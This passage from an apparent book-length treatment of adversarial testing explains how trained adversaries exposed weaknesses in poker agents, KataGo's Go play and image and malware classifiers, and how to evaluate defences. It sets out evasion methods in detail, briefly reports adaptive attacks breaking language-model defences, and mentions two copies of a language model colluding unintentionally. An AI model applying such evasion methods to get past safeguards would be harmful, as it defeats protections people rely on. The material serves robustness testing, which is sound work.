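The method was first tested in games where the exact best response could be computed. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the trained opponents won between 86% and almost 100% of what an exact best response would have won. In a simplified hold'em, the trained opponent won 99% of the possible winnings from a policy that acted at random, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a policy that always called, the trained opponent won only 69%, while local best response won 99% because it assumes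 that the rest of the hand will be checked or called, which was correct in this case. A tester who used only one of the two methods would have badly underestimated how much a perfect opponent could win from one of the policies.

Training an opponent also takes much longer than the exact calculation. In Leduc poker, training took 150 seconds and the exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second, so Timbers and colleagues recommend the exact method wherever it is feasible.

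A failed attack can mean that the policy is strong or that the learner never began to improve. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program at several stages of its training, their learner beat an early version but not later ones. They suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Exploitability is also a crude measure in games like chess, because a strong program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The amount of training needed to beat each program would at least distinguish the two.

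In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used trained opponents to test Solly, an agent for a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3 and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s". The others raise the bid or challenge it. If all of them challenge, the bidder can either have the digits counted or make a higher bid, but can use the second option only once.

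The researchers froze copies of Solly and trained a small network to beat them, with a separate opponent for each seat. In the two-player game, Solly lost $12 per 100 hands to these opponents, with a standard error of $3, at stakes of $1 a hand. Against elite human players, many of whom had played for high stakes on Wall Street, it lost $4 with a standard error of $10. The human match lasted only 100 hands, too few to show whether Solly had a weakness, but the 1,000 hands against the trained opponents showed that it did. The researchers also tested general-purpose language models as opponents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in a later revision of the paper. None came out ahead of Solly without help from Solly's own policy.

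Dewey and colleagues call their result a lower bound, since a better learner might win more. A network with layers four times as wide won no more, but this is only mildly reassuring because it was trained the same way and could have missed the same things. They could probably have computed an exact answer for the two-player version, which has only 18 possible bids and 27 possible hands. By a rough count, that gives at most about ten billion decision points, far fewer than in limit hold'em.

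With three players, a low score for the trained opponent is weaker evidence that a policy is robust, because even an equilibrium policy has no guarantee against two opponents who can help each other. The trained opponent's winnings fell from about 1 unit a round against an early version of Solly to about 0.25 against later versions, out of a possible 2. But when two copies of the language model o3 played Solly, one gained 15 units per 100 rounds while the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues think the copies colluded unintentionally, since each copy's bids revealed its hand to the other.

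### Profiting from weak rivals

Perfect play can earn little from weak opponents in poker too. Timbers and colleagues found that a near-perfect Leduc policy won only 30% of what a best response would have won against a weak learned policy. The 70% caller in the one-bet game risks losing chips instead, since it gains 0.10 chips a hand from constant bluffers but loses 0.10 to anyone who never bluffs.

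In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) built an agent designed to get both benefits by adapting to its opponent. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to adjust its play based on earlier hands in the session. They trained it partly against strong copies of itself and partly against hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. They tested it in Leduc and in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single bet. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last column averages the paper's best-response figures for the individual opponents.

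| Game and rivals | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden | AlphaExploitem, earlier hands visible | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, rivals used in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new rivals | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, rivals used in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new rivals | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Most of the agent's gain over equilibrium play came from using information from earlier hands. In Leduc poker, the gain carried over to opponents it had never faced, but it carried over less well in Kuhn poker, where the agent's share of the possible winnings fell from over 90% to about half.

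The evidence that AlphaExploitem is safe is much weaker. Murgoci and colleagues had it play an equilibrium policy in Leduc and found that it came close to breaking even, but the 70% caller would pass that test perfectly. A stronger test would train an opponent against AlphaExploitem and let that opponent plan over a whole session, since an agent that learns from earlier hands gives a rival a reason to play those hands deceptively. The rival could bluff often in small pots until the agent began calling too much, and then bet only with winning hands. The weak players in the experiment followed fixed scripts, and the one most like this rival only switched between two styles every 50 hands. Brown and Sandholm avoided this danger by mostly not trying to exploit the professionals' mistakes.

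It is also unclear how much of its profit AlphaExploitem would keep in a full-sized game. Murgoci and colleagues expect a useful range of weak players to be harder to write for Texas hold'em, and their agent can remember only a limited number of hands. The same technique can have opposite effects even in two small games. Brown and Sandholm tested a shortcut that recomputes the end of a hand, assuming the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. It cut exploitability from 91 to 6 mbb a hand in one small poker variant, but raised it from 41 to 397 in a larger variant that still had only two betting rounds.

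## Training an opponent to find the weakness: Go

Nobody can calculate a best response to a Go program, because the game has too many positions. A tester can instead freeze a copy of the program and train an opponent to beat it. The frozen copy always responds to a given position with the same move probabilities, so the opponent can treat it as part of the environment. This turns the game into a single-player learning problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can then search for a best response.

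### Robots that won lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to exploit weaknesses in simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a two-legged runner wins by crossing a line and a blocker wins by preventing it. The original blocker won 47% of games, while their blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner, which received the positions of the blocker's joints as input, responded with bad moves. Training the new blocker took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner.

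To test whether the new, contorted blocker won just by getting in the way, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the new blocker in 99% of games, but the original blocker's win rate rose to 78%. Odd behaviour alone didn't explain the new blocker's wins either, since blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games.

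These robots were much less capable than people, so stronger programs might not have had such weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues pitted their trained opponents, which also search ahead, against a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program. At Go, their opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits a move, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite. The replica had never played a human, but Wang and colleagues estimate that its strength at 800 visits was somewhere between about the world's top 300 and slightly better than the best human.

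### How the attack on KataGo worked

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional when it chooses moves directly from those probabilities, without searching ahead. It normally does search, and the researchers estimate that it plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits a move.

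The attacking program, called the adversary, played against a frozen KataGo, called the victim. In self-play, a network learns from the moves of both sides, but the adversary learned only from its own turns because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also searched ahead, usually with 600 visits a move. An ordinary Go program uses its own network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense in self-play because both players are the same. The adversary used its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for the replies. Suppose a move would lose to the correct reply, but KataGo's network gives that reply only a 5% probability. An ordinary search would probably reject the move, while the adversary's search would mostly explore other replies and might rate the move highly.

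This method predicts KataGo's replies accurately when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches. The adversary could correct for this by simulating KataGo's whole search for every reply it predicts, but the computation required would grow in proportion to KataGo's search budget. The researchers therefore used full simulation only in some experiments.

The adversary started with random weights. A player like that loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. Like KataGo in its own training, the adversary also learned to predict details such as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost. The researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. In their longer training run, they then raised the latest version's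 search budget in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, moving up each time the adversary won 75% of its games.

### The passing attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of it than their opponent. A player may pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game.

The adversary first learned to make KataGo pass too early. It secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, scattered a few stones there and passed, and KataGo lost by passing in reply. With 600 visits a move, the adversary won 99.9% of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

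Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, removed them and declared KataGo the winner. The computer rules used in these games remove only stones that are certain to die, and they award an empty area to a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour. The scattered stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting.

In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), Gleave, McLean and colleagues report that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, since it works only under computer rules. They reply that KataGo has no built-in idea of how people play Go, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. Wang and colleagues add that KataGo had trained on this type of scoring at least as often as on any other, and that its network received the rules as an input. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo play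 more like a human.

KataGo did misjudge the game it was set to play. In a sample of 250 games, its network predicted after its final move that it would win by an average of 135 points, when it was about to lose by 86. But the objection is partly right, because the attack reveals little about how well KataGo judges ordinary positions, and a small amount of search defeats the attack. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games, but 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 32 visits, it could no longer exploit KataGo.

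### The cyclic attack

The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. The researchers repeated the training against the patched version and found the cyclic attack, which does not depend on the scoring rules.

In Go, stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling all its liberties. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once. It can also survive by connecting to a safe group or by capturing some of the stones around it.

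The cyclic adversary begins by building a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could usually save the ring at this stage, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. The ring is so large that losing it decides the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo used 1,600 visits a move and estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began its small group on move 20 and started to surround KataGo's ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In many games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

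KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network fails to track where a ring of stones begins. As information about liberties passes from stone to stone around the loop, the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested several versions of KataGo on pairs of nearly identical positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but barely affected the real state of the game. The networks' evaluations changed dramatically, which supports the idea that the ring causes the error but doesn't prove that double counting is the reason.

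The table gives the cyclic adversary's results with 600 visits a move.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are less certain. A 72% win rate over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. To finish those games in a reasonable time, the researchers also split KataGo's search across many parallel threads (1,024 at ten million visits), which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits.

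More search helped KataGo in some positions. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, an expert picked the last position from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of these positions. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it chose a losing move even with a billion. Ten million visits already take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, so a program playing under normal time limits couldn't rely on search to avoid this attack.

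Training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Under the training-compute standard described earlier, KataGo's relative robustness at the 10% level is therefore at most 7.6% with this much search.

### Other programs and human players

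Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

People were much better at adapting the attack. Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur player on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits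 each. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

Retraining has made KataGo harder to beat in this way, but by mid-2024 researchers had trained new adversaries that beat the defended versions too.

### A specific weakness or a stronger player

Results against people make it very unlikely that the adversary was simply a better Go player than KataGo, trained by a more efficient method. A Go novice on the team beat both the passing and the cyclic adversaries. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 public games on KGS, where it ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It is therefore part of a non-transitive loop in which it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary.

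This evidence is limited because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, so it may have played worse against them than it could have. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because their adversaries often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo. The passing adversary, for example, ended up winning only about 22% of games against an older, weaker version without search.

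This difficulty does not apply to Pelrine's games. After learning one tactic, he could regularly beat a program that the world's top professionals couldn't, though the tactic did not make him better than them at Go in general. In July 2024, Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* quoted Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### How much gray-box access matters

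Gray-box access let the adversary query KataGo's network on any position, including those it was considering in its search. Better predictions of KataGo's moves would have won the adversary more games. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those losses it made a mistake from a winning position. When the researchers had it also simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five. This took 10 simulated visits per reply in one position and 100,000 in another.

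An attacker needs much less access to exploit a known weakness than to find a new one. Pelrine could not see the other bot's weights or query its network, and he didn't have a large collection of its games to study. A company therefore can't rely on keeping its program private if attackers can practise on a similar public one. Limiting queries may still make new weaknesses harder to find, since the cyclic adversary needed about a million training games. Training an adversary doesn't always require gray-box access. Gleave and colleagues' robots learned by playing against the victim and observing its moves, although they could play unlimited games.

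A company testing its own program has little reason to withhold any access it can give its test team. If the attack succeeds, the team can retry it without that access to see whether an outsider could use it.

### When the search finds nothing

A successful attack shows that a system is at least that exploitable, but a failed attack may only mean that the adversary needed more training. After about 220 million training steps, the cyclic adversary consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against it at 4,096 visits. By 545 million steps in the same run, it was winning 95.7% of games against KataGo with that much search. A tester who stopped at 220 million steps might have concluded that search made KataGo safe.

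Simple attacks could also have given false reassurance. Wang and colleagues wrote several by hand, such as playing random moves near the edge or copying KataGo's moves in mirror image. None worked well against the patched KataGo, even when it played without search. Go players had also practised against KataGo and analysed games with it for years, and the researchers know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

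Even a successful search may miss other weaknesses. When the researchers started an adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, it found a flaw that the patch had created. In some positions, whoever moves first in a corner loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo was not allowed to pass, so it lost the stones.

A failed search shows only that one method, with a certain starting point, level of access and amount of computing, did not find a way to win. The failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the same method succeeds against a version with a known weakness. Timbers and colleagues ran this kind of check on simple poker policies.

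### Games that both sides can lose

In Go, the adversary can hurt KataGo only by winning. In many other situations, such as driving, both sides can lose, and an adversary can ruin the victim's result by ruining its own. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task like driving.

Suppose the victim and an adversary meet in a narrow corridor. If they pass safely, each scores 1, and if they step into each other's way, each scores 0. Only the adversary can also lie down and block the corridor, which gives each −1. An adversary rewarded for lowering the victim's score will always lie down. The victim then scores −1 whatever it does, so we learn nothing about its policy from the test.

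Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They work through a similar game and propose limiting the adversary to rational policies:

minimise U_victim(π_victim, π_adversary), where π_adversary is a best response to some partner policy π′

Here U_victim is the victim's average score, and π′ need not be the victim's own policy. Lying down in the corridor is not the best response to anyone, so the rule excludes it. If the victim always steps to one side, the adversary can still choose the side that blocks it, because that choice would suit a partner who steps the other way. The victim then scores 0, but it can fix this fault by choosing each side half the time, which would average 0.5 against any rational partner. In a zero-sum game, the rule changes nothing, because the policy that hurts the victim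 most is already the best response to the victim.

Rational Policy Gradient applies the rule by adding a third player called a manipulator. The adversary mainly learns to score well with the manipulator, so it gets no direct reward for harming the victim. The manipulator calculates how changes in its play would alter what the adversary learns next, and chooses the changes that make the adversary more harmful to the victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

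They tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. A cook trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the rational adversary. The adversary moved anticlockwise around the kitchen, but the self-play cook could work only with a partner who moved clockwise, so the two got stuck facing each other. By contrast, earlier methods rewarded cooks for scoring low with unfamiliar partners, and some of those cooks stood in front of the plate dispenser.

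In another test, two players scored 1 if they met and produced coins of the same colour, and 0 otherwise. The table compares three victims under an ordinary attack and two rational attacks. The regret attack searches for a partner with whom the victim does badly but another player does well.

| How the victim trained | Score at end of training | Ordinary attack | Rational attack | Rational regret attack |
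|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational regret adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary attack couldn't distinguish the victims, because the adversary collected no coins. The rational attack made the self-play victim look the safest of the three. Only the regret attack exposed that victim's weakness.

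Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their method always produces a rational adversary, and they tested it only in fairly small games. Their rule also allows behaviour that makes sense only with a partner who may not exist. In their version of the game of chicken, two players each lose 10 points if neither gives way. An adversary that never gives way counts as rational, because its policy is the best response to a player who always gives way. A team testing a self-driving car this way would still have to decide which kinds of aggressive driver the car is likely to meet.

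## Testing security classifiers against attackers who adapt

Spam filters, malware detectors and many image classifiers sort inputs into allowed and forbidden. Attackers gain when a forbidden input gets through. Adding a few words to an email can be enough to get spam past a filter, and attackers rarely need anything like the million training games used for the cyclic attack on KataGo.

### A game between filter and spammer

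In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game. Their naive Bayes filter scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email, adds up the scores and blocks any email whose total exceeds a threshold. The spammer knows every score. He gains 20 units for each spam that gets through and loses 1 unit for each word he adds, so he can add up to 20 words to an email without a net loss.

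Suppose an email's score is 3 points over the threshold, and the spammer can add ordinary words that each lower the score by 0.8. Three words would lower it by only 2.4, so the spammer adds four and gets the email through, for a profit of 16 units.

The researchers then built a filter that accounts for this. For each email, it calculates which spam messages the spammer would have altered to produce that email, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. Because the spammer would have disguised any obvious spam, the filter also treats an email that looks like undisguised spam as more likely to be legitimate. The new filter raised fewer false alarms than the old one.

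Both filters were tested on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the spam messages got through.

| What the spammer may do | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

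The last column makes the new filter look safer than it is, because the spammer in this test was still attacking the old one. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns, with the spammer learning an approximate copy of the current filter before each round. The game never settled, because words that made an email look innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that they no longer did so in the next. The spammer then dropped them, and they began to look innocent again. The new filter still did much better than an ordinary one in every round.

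### Splitting the data by date

A tester should first split the data by date, so that the system is trained on older cases and tested only on newer attacks. Many researchers split at random instead. Malware authors release many variants of the same program, so a random split usually puts variants from each family in both the training and test data. In real use, a detector must also classify families that did not exist when it was trained.

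Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that unrealistic test data had inflated the published F1 scores of Android malware detectors, which had reached 0.99 out of 1. An F1 score combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In an extended version of the study, also titled *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested two detectors on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. The detectors were Drebin, a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

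| How the researchers split the apps | Drebin's F1 | DeepDrebin's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, across all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| By date, training on 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The age of the training data may not explain the whole drop, because the random split also let the detectors train on far more apps. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) avoids this problem by giving both splits the same number of training and test samples per family. A classifier of malware files rendered as images identified the right family 45.4% of the time on random splits and 20.6% on a date-based split. But about 18% of the test images in the random splits had a near-duplicate in the training data, compared with 2.3% in the date-based split, so the gap reflects both fewer near-duplicates and newer malware.

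Kan and colleagues give three rules for splitting data fairly into training and test sets. Every training example must be older than every test example. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, because otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

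The share of malicious apps affects a detector's F1 score even when the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, for an F1 of 0.89.

Later data can also leak into training before the split. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that if researchers rescale features using the whole dataset before splitting it, nothing they do afterward can repair the results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) recommends averaging over several split dates, since a detector can do well on a single date by chance. With this averaging, Drebin and DeepDrebin scored almost the same on a measure of performance over time (0.72 and 0.70), but DeepDrebin's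 results varied more from date to date.

Splitting data by date tests a system on new kinds of attack only if some appeared after the cut-off. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that a network intrusion detector built from decision trees caught 99.8% of attacks when it was trained on earlier traffic from every attack family and tested on later traffic. When a whole family was left out of training, the same type of detector caught an average of only 40.2% of that family's attacks, though it resisted 99.8% of attempts to disguise attacks from families in its training data. To measure how a detector handles new kinds of attack, a tester therefore has to hold out whole families rather than rely on results against disguised attacks.

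### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The next step is a static test on known attacks, which takes little effort. A failure proves that the classifier is vulnerable, because real attackers can use the same attacks, but a pass is only weak evidence of robustness, because attackers can adapt as the bank's fraudsters did.

The tester then mounts an adaptive attack. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the tester should design it only after the developers have fully specified the defence. If they then change the defence, the tester has to attack again. An attack that broke an earlier defence isn't adaptive if the tester simply reuses it on a new one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that researchers often made this mistake.

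Finding a system's weak points usually takes several attacks, and the tester should combine their results for each input. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and another also fools it on 40, with 10 images in common. Each attack alone leaves the classifier 60% accurate, but an opponent who can use both will fool it on 70 images, so its accuracy is at most 30%.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

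For a linear classifier, the tester can calculate the best attack exactly. Suppose a malware detector multiplies three features of a file by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results and a constant, and blocks the file if the score is above zero. A malicious file scores 1.2. An opponent who can move every feature by up to d should lower the first feature, raise the second and lower the third. The score then falls by

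2d + 1d + 0.5d = 3.5d

The file stays blocked as long as 3.5d is less than 1.2, so the decision is safe up to about d = 0.34. In general, the largest safe change is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. An opponent who stays within this limit can't change the decision, regardless of skill or resources.

The answer depends on the threat model. If the opponent can't alter the first feature without breaking the malware, the score falls by only 1.5d and the decision is safe up to d = 0.8. If d limits the total change across all three features, the opponent's best attack is to change only the first, and the decision is safe up to d = 0.6.

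*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assigns each feature its own level of effort per unit of change. If the first feature takes an effort of 5 per unit and the other two take 1, the opponent should leave the first one alone. Raising the second by just over 1.2 gets the file through with an effort of about 1.2, while lowering the first by 0.6 would take 3.

The same arithmetic helps explain why changes too small to notice can fool an image classifier. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier gave each number a weight of 0.01, an opponent who changed every number by 0.03 could lower the score by 0.92.

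Most image classifiers are neural networks, which have no such formula. But for very small changes to an image, a network usually behaves much like a linear classifier with the network's gradient as its weights. The gradient measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. An attacker can calculate the gradient, move every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, and repeat, without exceeding the limit. This method, called projected gradient descent, may miss the worst change.

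### Plotting accuracy against the attacker's budget

Testers often report accuracy at a single limit on how much an attacker can change an input, which can be misleading. Suppose detectors A and B both block five malicious files in their original form. An attacker must change the files by at least 0.1, 0.2, 0.34, 0.6 and 1.0 to get them past A, and by at least 0.25 each to get them past B. At a limit of 0.22, A blocks three of the files and B blocks all five. At a limit of 0.3, A still blocks three, but B blocks none.

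*Adversarial Frontiers* therefore argues that testers should base an evaluation on the whole curve, which shows the share of inputs a system still classifies correctly as the permitted change grows. Carlini and colleagues suggest the median change needed to fool the system as the most useful single number. This is 0.34 for detector A and 0.25 for detector B.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of queries or attack steps. Two defences may both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. The second defence is more resistant by this measure, which could matter a great deal for a fraud filter that suspends an account after 20 refused payments.

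### Checking that the attack works

As in poker and Go, an attack may fail because it is faulty rather than because the defence is strong. The easiest way to expose a faulty attack is to remove the limit on how much it may change the image. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so the classifier's accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the tester is applying the attack incorrectly.

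Tramèr and colleagues found a defence whose own published tests failed this check. Its developers had let attackers change each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to half the range from black to white, which is enough to turn any digit into a solid grey square, yet the classifier still labelled some of the altered images correctly. The defence also relied on random numbers, and the researchers noticed that it misclassified an unaltered image 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

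*Obfuscated Gradients* lists other signs of a faulty attack: random changes succeed where following the gradient fails, an attack that takes many steps does worse than one that takes a single step, an attacker who can see inside the network does worse than one who can't, or accuracy stops falling as the limit on the size of the change grows. Even an attack that shows none of these signs may be weak at small limits, where it is hardest to find a change that works.

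### How published image defences failed

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly broke image defences that had done well in their developers' own tests. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combining several weak defences gave little more protection than using one. *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018) examines nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which had been claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, deliberately or by accident. This stopped the standard attack but left the classifier nearly as easy to fool. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

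One of the seven, thermometer encoding, converted the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so there is no gradient to follow. The researchers replaced the abrupt steps with a smooth slope when they calculated the gradient and kept the real defence for everything else. Its developers had combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone. The original paper contained a warning sign, because images designed to fool a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than under the paper's own attack with full access.

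Developers responded by testing more of their new defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Yet when Tramèr's team attacked thirteen recent defences, it broke all of them, mostly with attacks simpler than those the developers had tried.

One of these defences kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the image made the output jump unpredictably. Its developers tested it with an attack that ran for 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran theirs for 100 steps, averaging the gradient at each step over 20,000 random variations of the image to smooth out the jumps.

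The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the defences from the two studies. In each case, attackers could change every pixel by about 3% of its full range.

| Defence | Developers' test | Later adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the image first | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
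| Keeping only the strongest signals, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

An attack that averaged over many random choices defeated the resizing defence. Its developers had considered essentially the same attack and dismissed it as computationally impossible.

Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, and for most of them, attack success rates near zero had originally been reported. The paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

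### Where the benchmarks stand

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that researchers still test attacks on different models, with inconsistent code and unequal computing budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* addresses this by running the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every model it ranks.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in that ranking with ordinary ones. The largest category, with 98 models, uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The most robust of these models classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack. Without an attack, it classifies 93.6% correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Defences have improved since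 2018, when the best one in the *Obfuscated Gradients* study kept 47% accuracy under almost the same limit, but the newest of the 98 models dates from 2024.

A fixed set of attacks also has a weakness as a test because, as Tramèr and colleagues concluded, adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. The benchmark reduces this problem by excluding some kinds of defence known to block standard attacks without making a classifier robust. A developer with an unusual defence therefore can't rely on AutoAttack alone and needs someone to attack that defence specifically.

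### Whether the assumed attacker is too strong

Some critics reply that no real attacker has the knowledge and computing power that these tests assume. Dalvi and colleagues themselves thought it unlikely that a spammer would know every detail of a filter. Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic, but they showed that by querying a linear classifier, an attacker can learn enough to evade it, and they demonstrated this on real spam data.

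An attacker who sees only whether the three-feature detector blocks a file can learn the ratio of its weights in 30 queries. He lowers the first feature until the file gets through, which takes a change of 0.6. He then goes back to the original file and does the same with the second feature alone, which takes 1.2, and the third alone, which takes 2.4. From these distances he can work out that the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.5, which is enough to plan the best attack. If he searches a range of 4 units for each feature and halves it with each query, ten queries are enough to find, to within 0.004, the change that gets the file through.

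The same method would take 100,000 queries for a detector with 10,000 features, and a company that watches for unusual activity would probably notice. The objection is therefore strong when attackers get few tries, cannot obtain a similar system to practise on and lose something whenever they fail. It also holds when they can't make the changes that the test allows. For instance, someone trying to get past a gate camera can wear a hat or a mask but normally can't adjust individual pixels.

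It is much weaker for software that anyone can download, or a service that answers unlimited queries. Hiding the network's internals may not help much either, because Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks using only a classifier's final answer can work as well as attacks using the gradient, if they run for long enough. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. As with a Go program, the tester can start with a very strong attacker, repeat any successful attack with realistic limits on knowledge, queries and permitted changes, and report both results.

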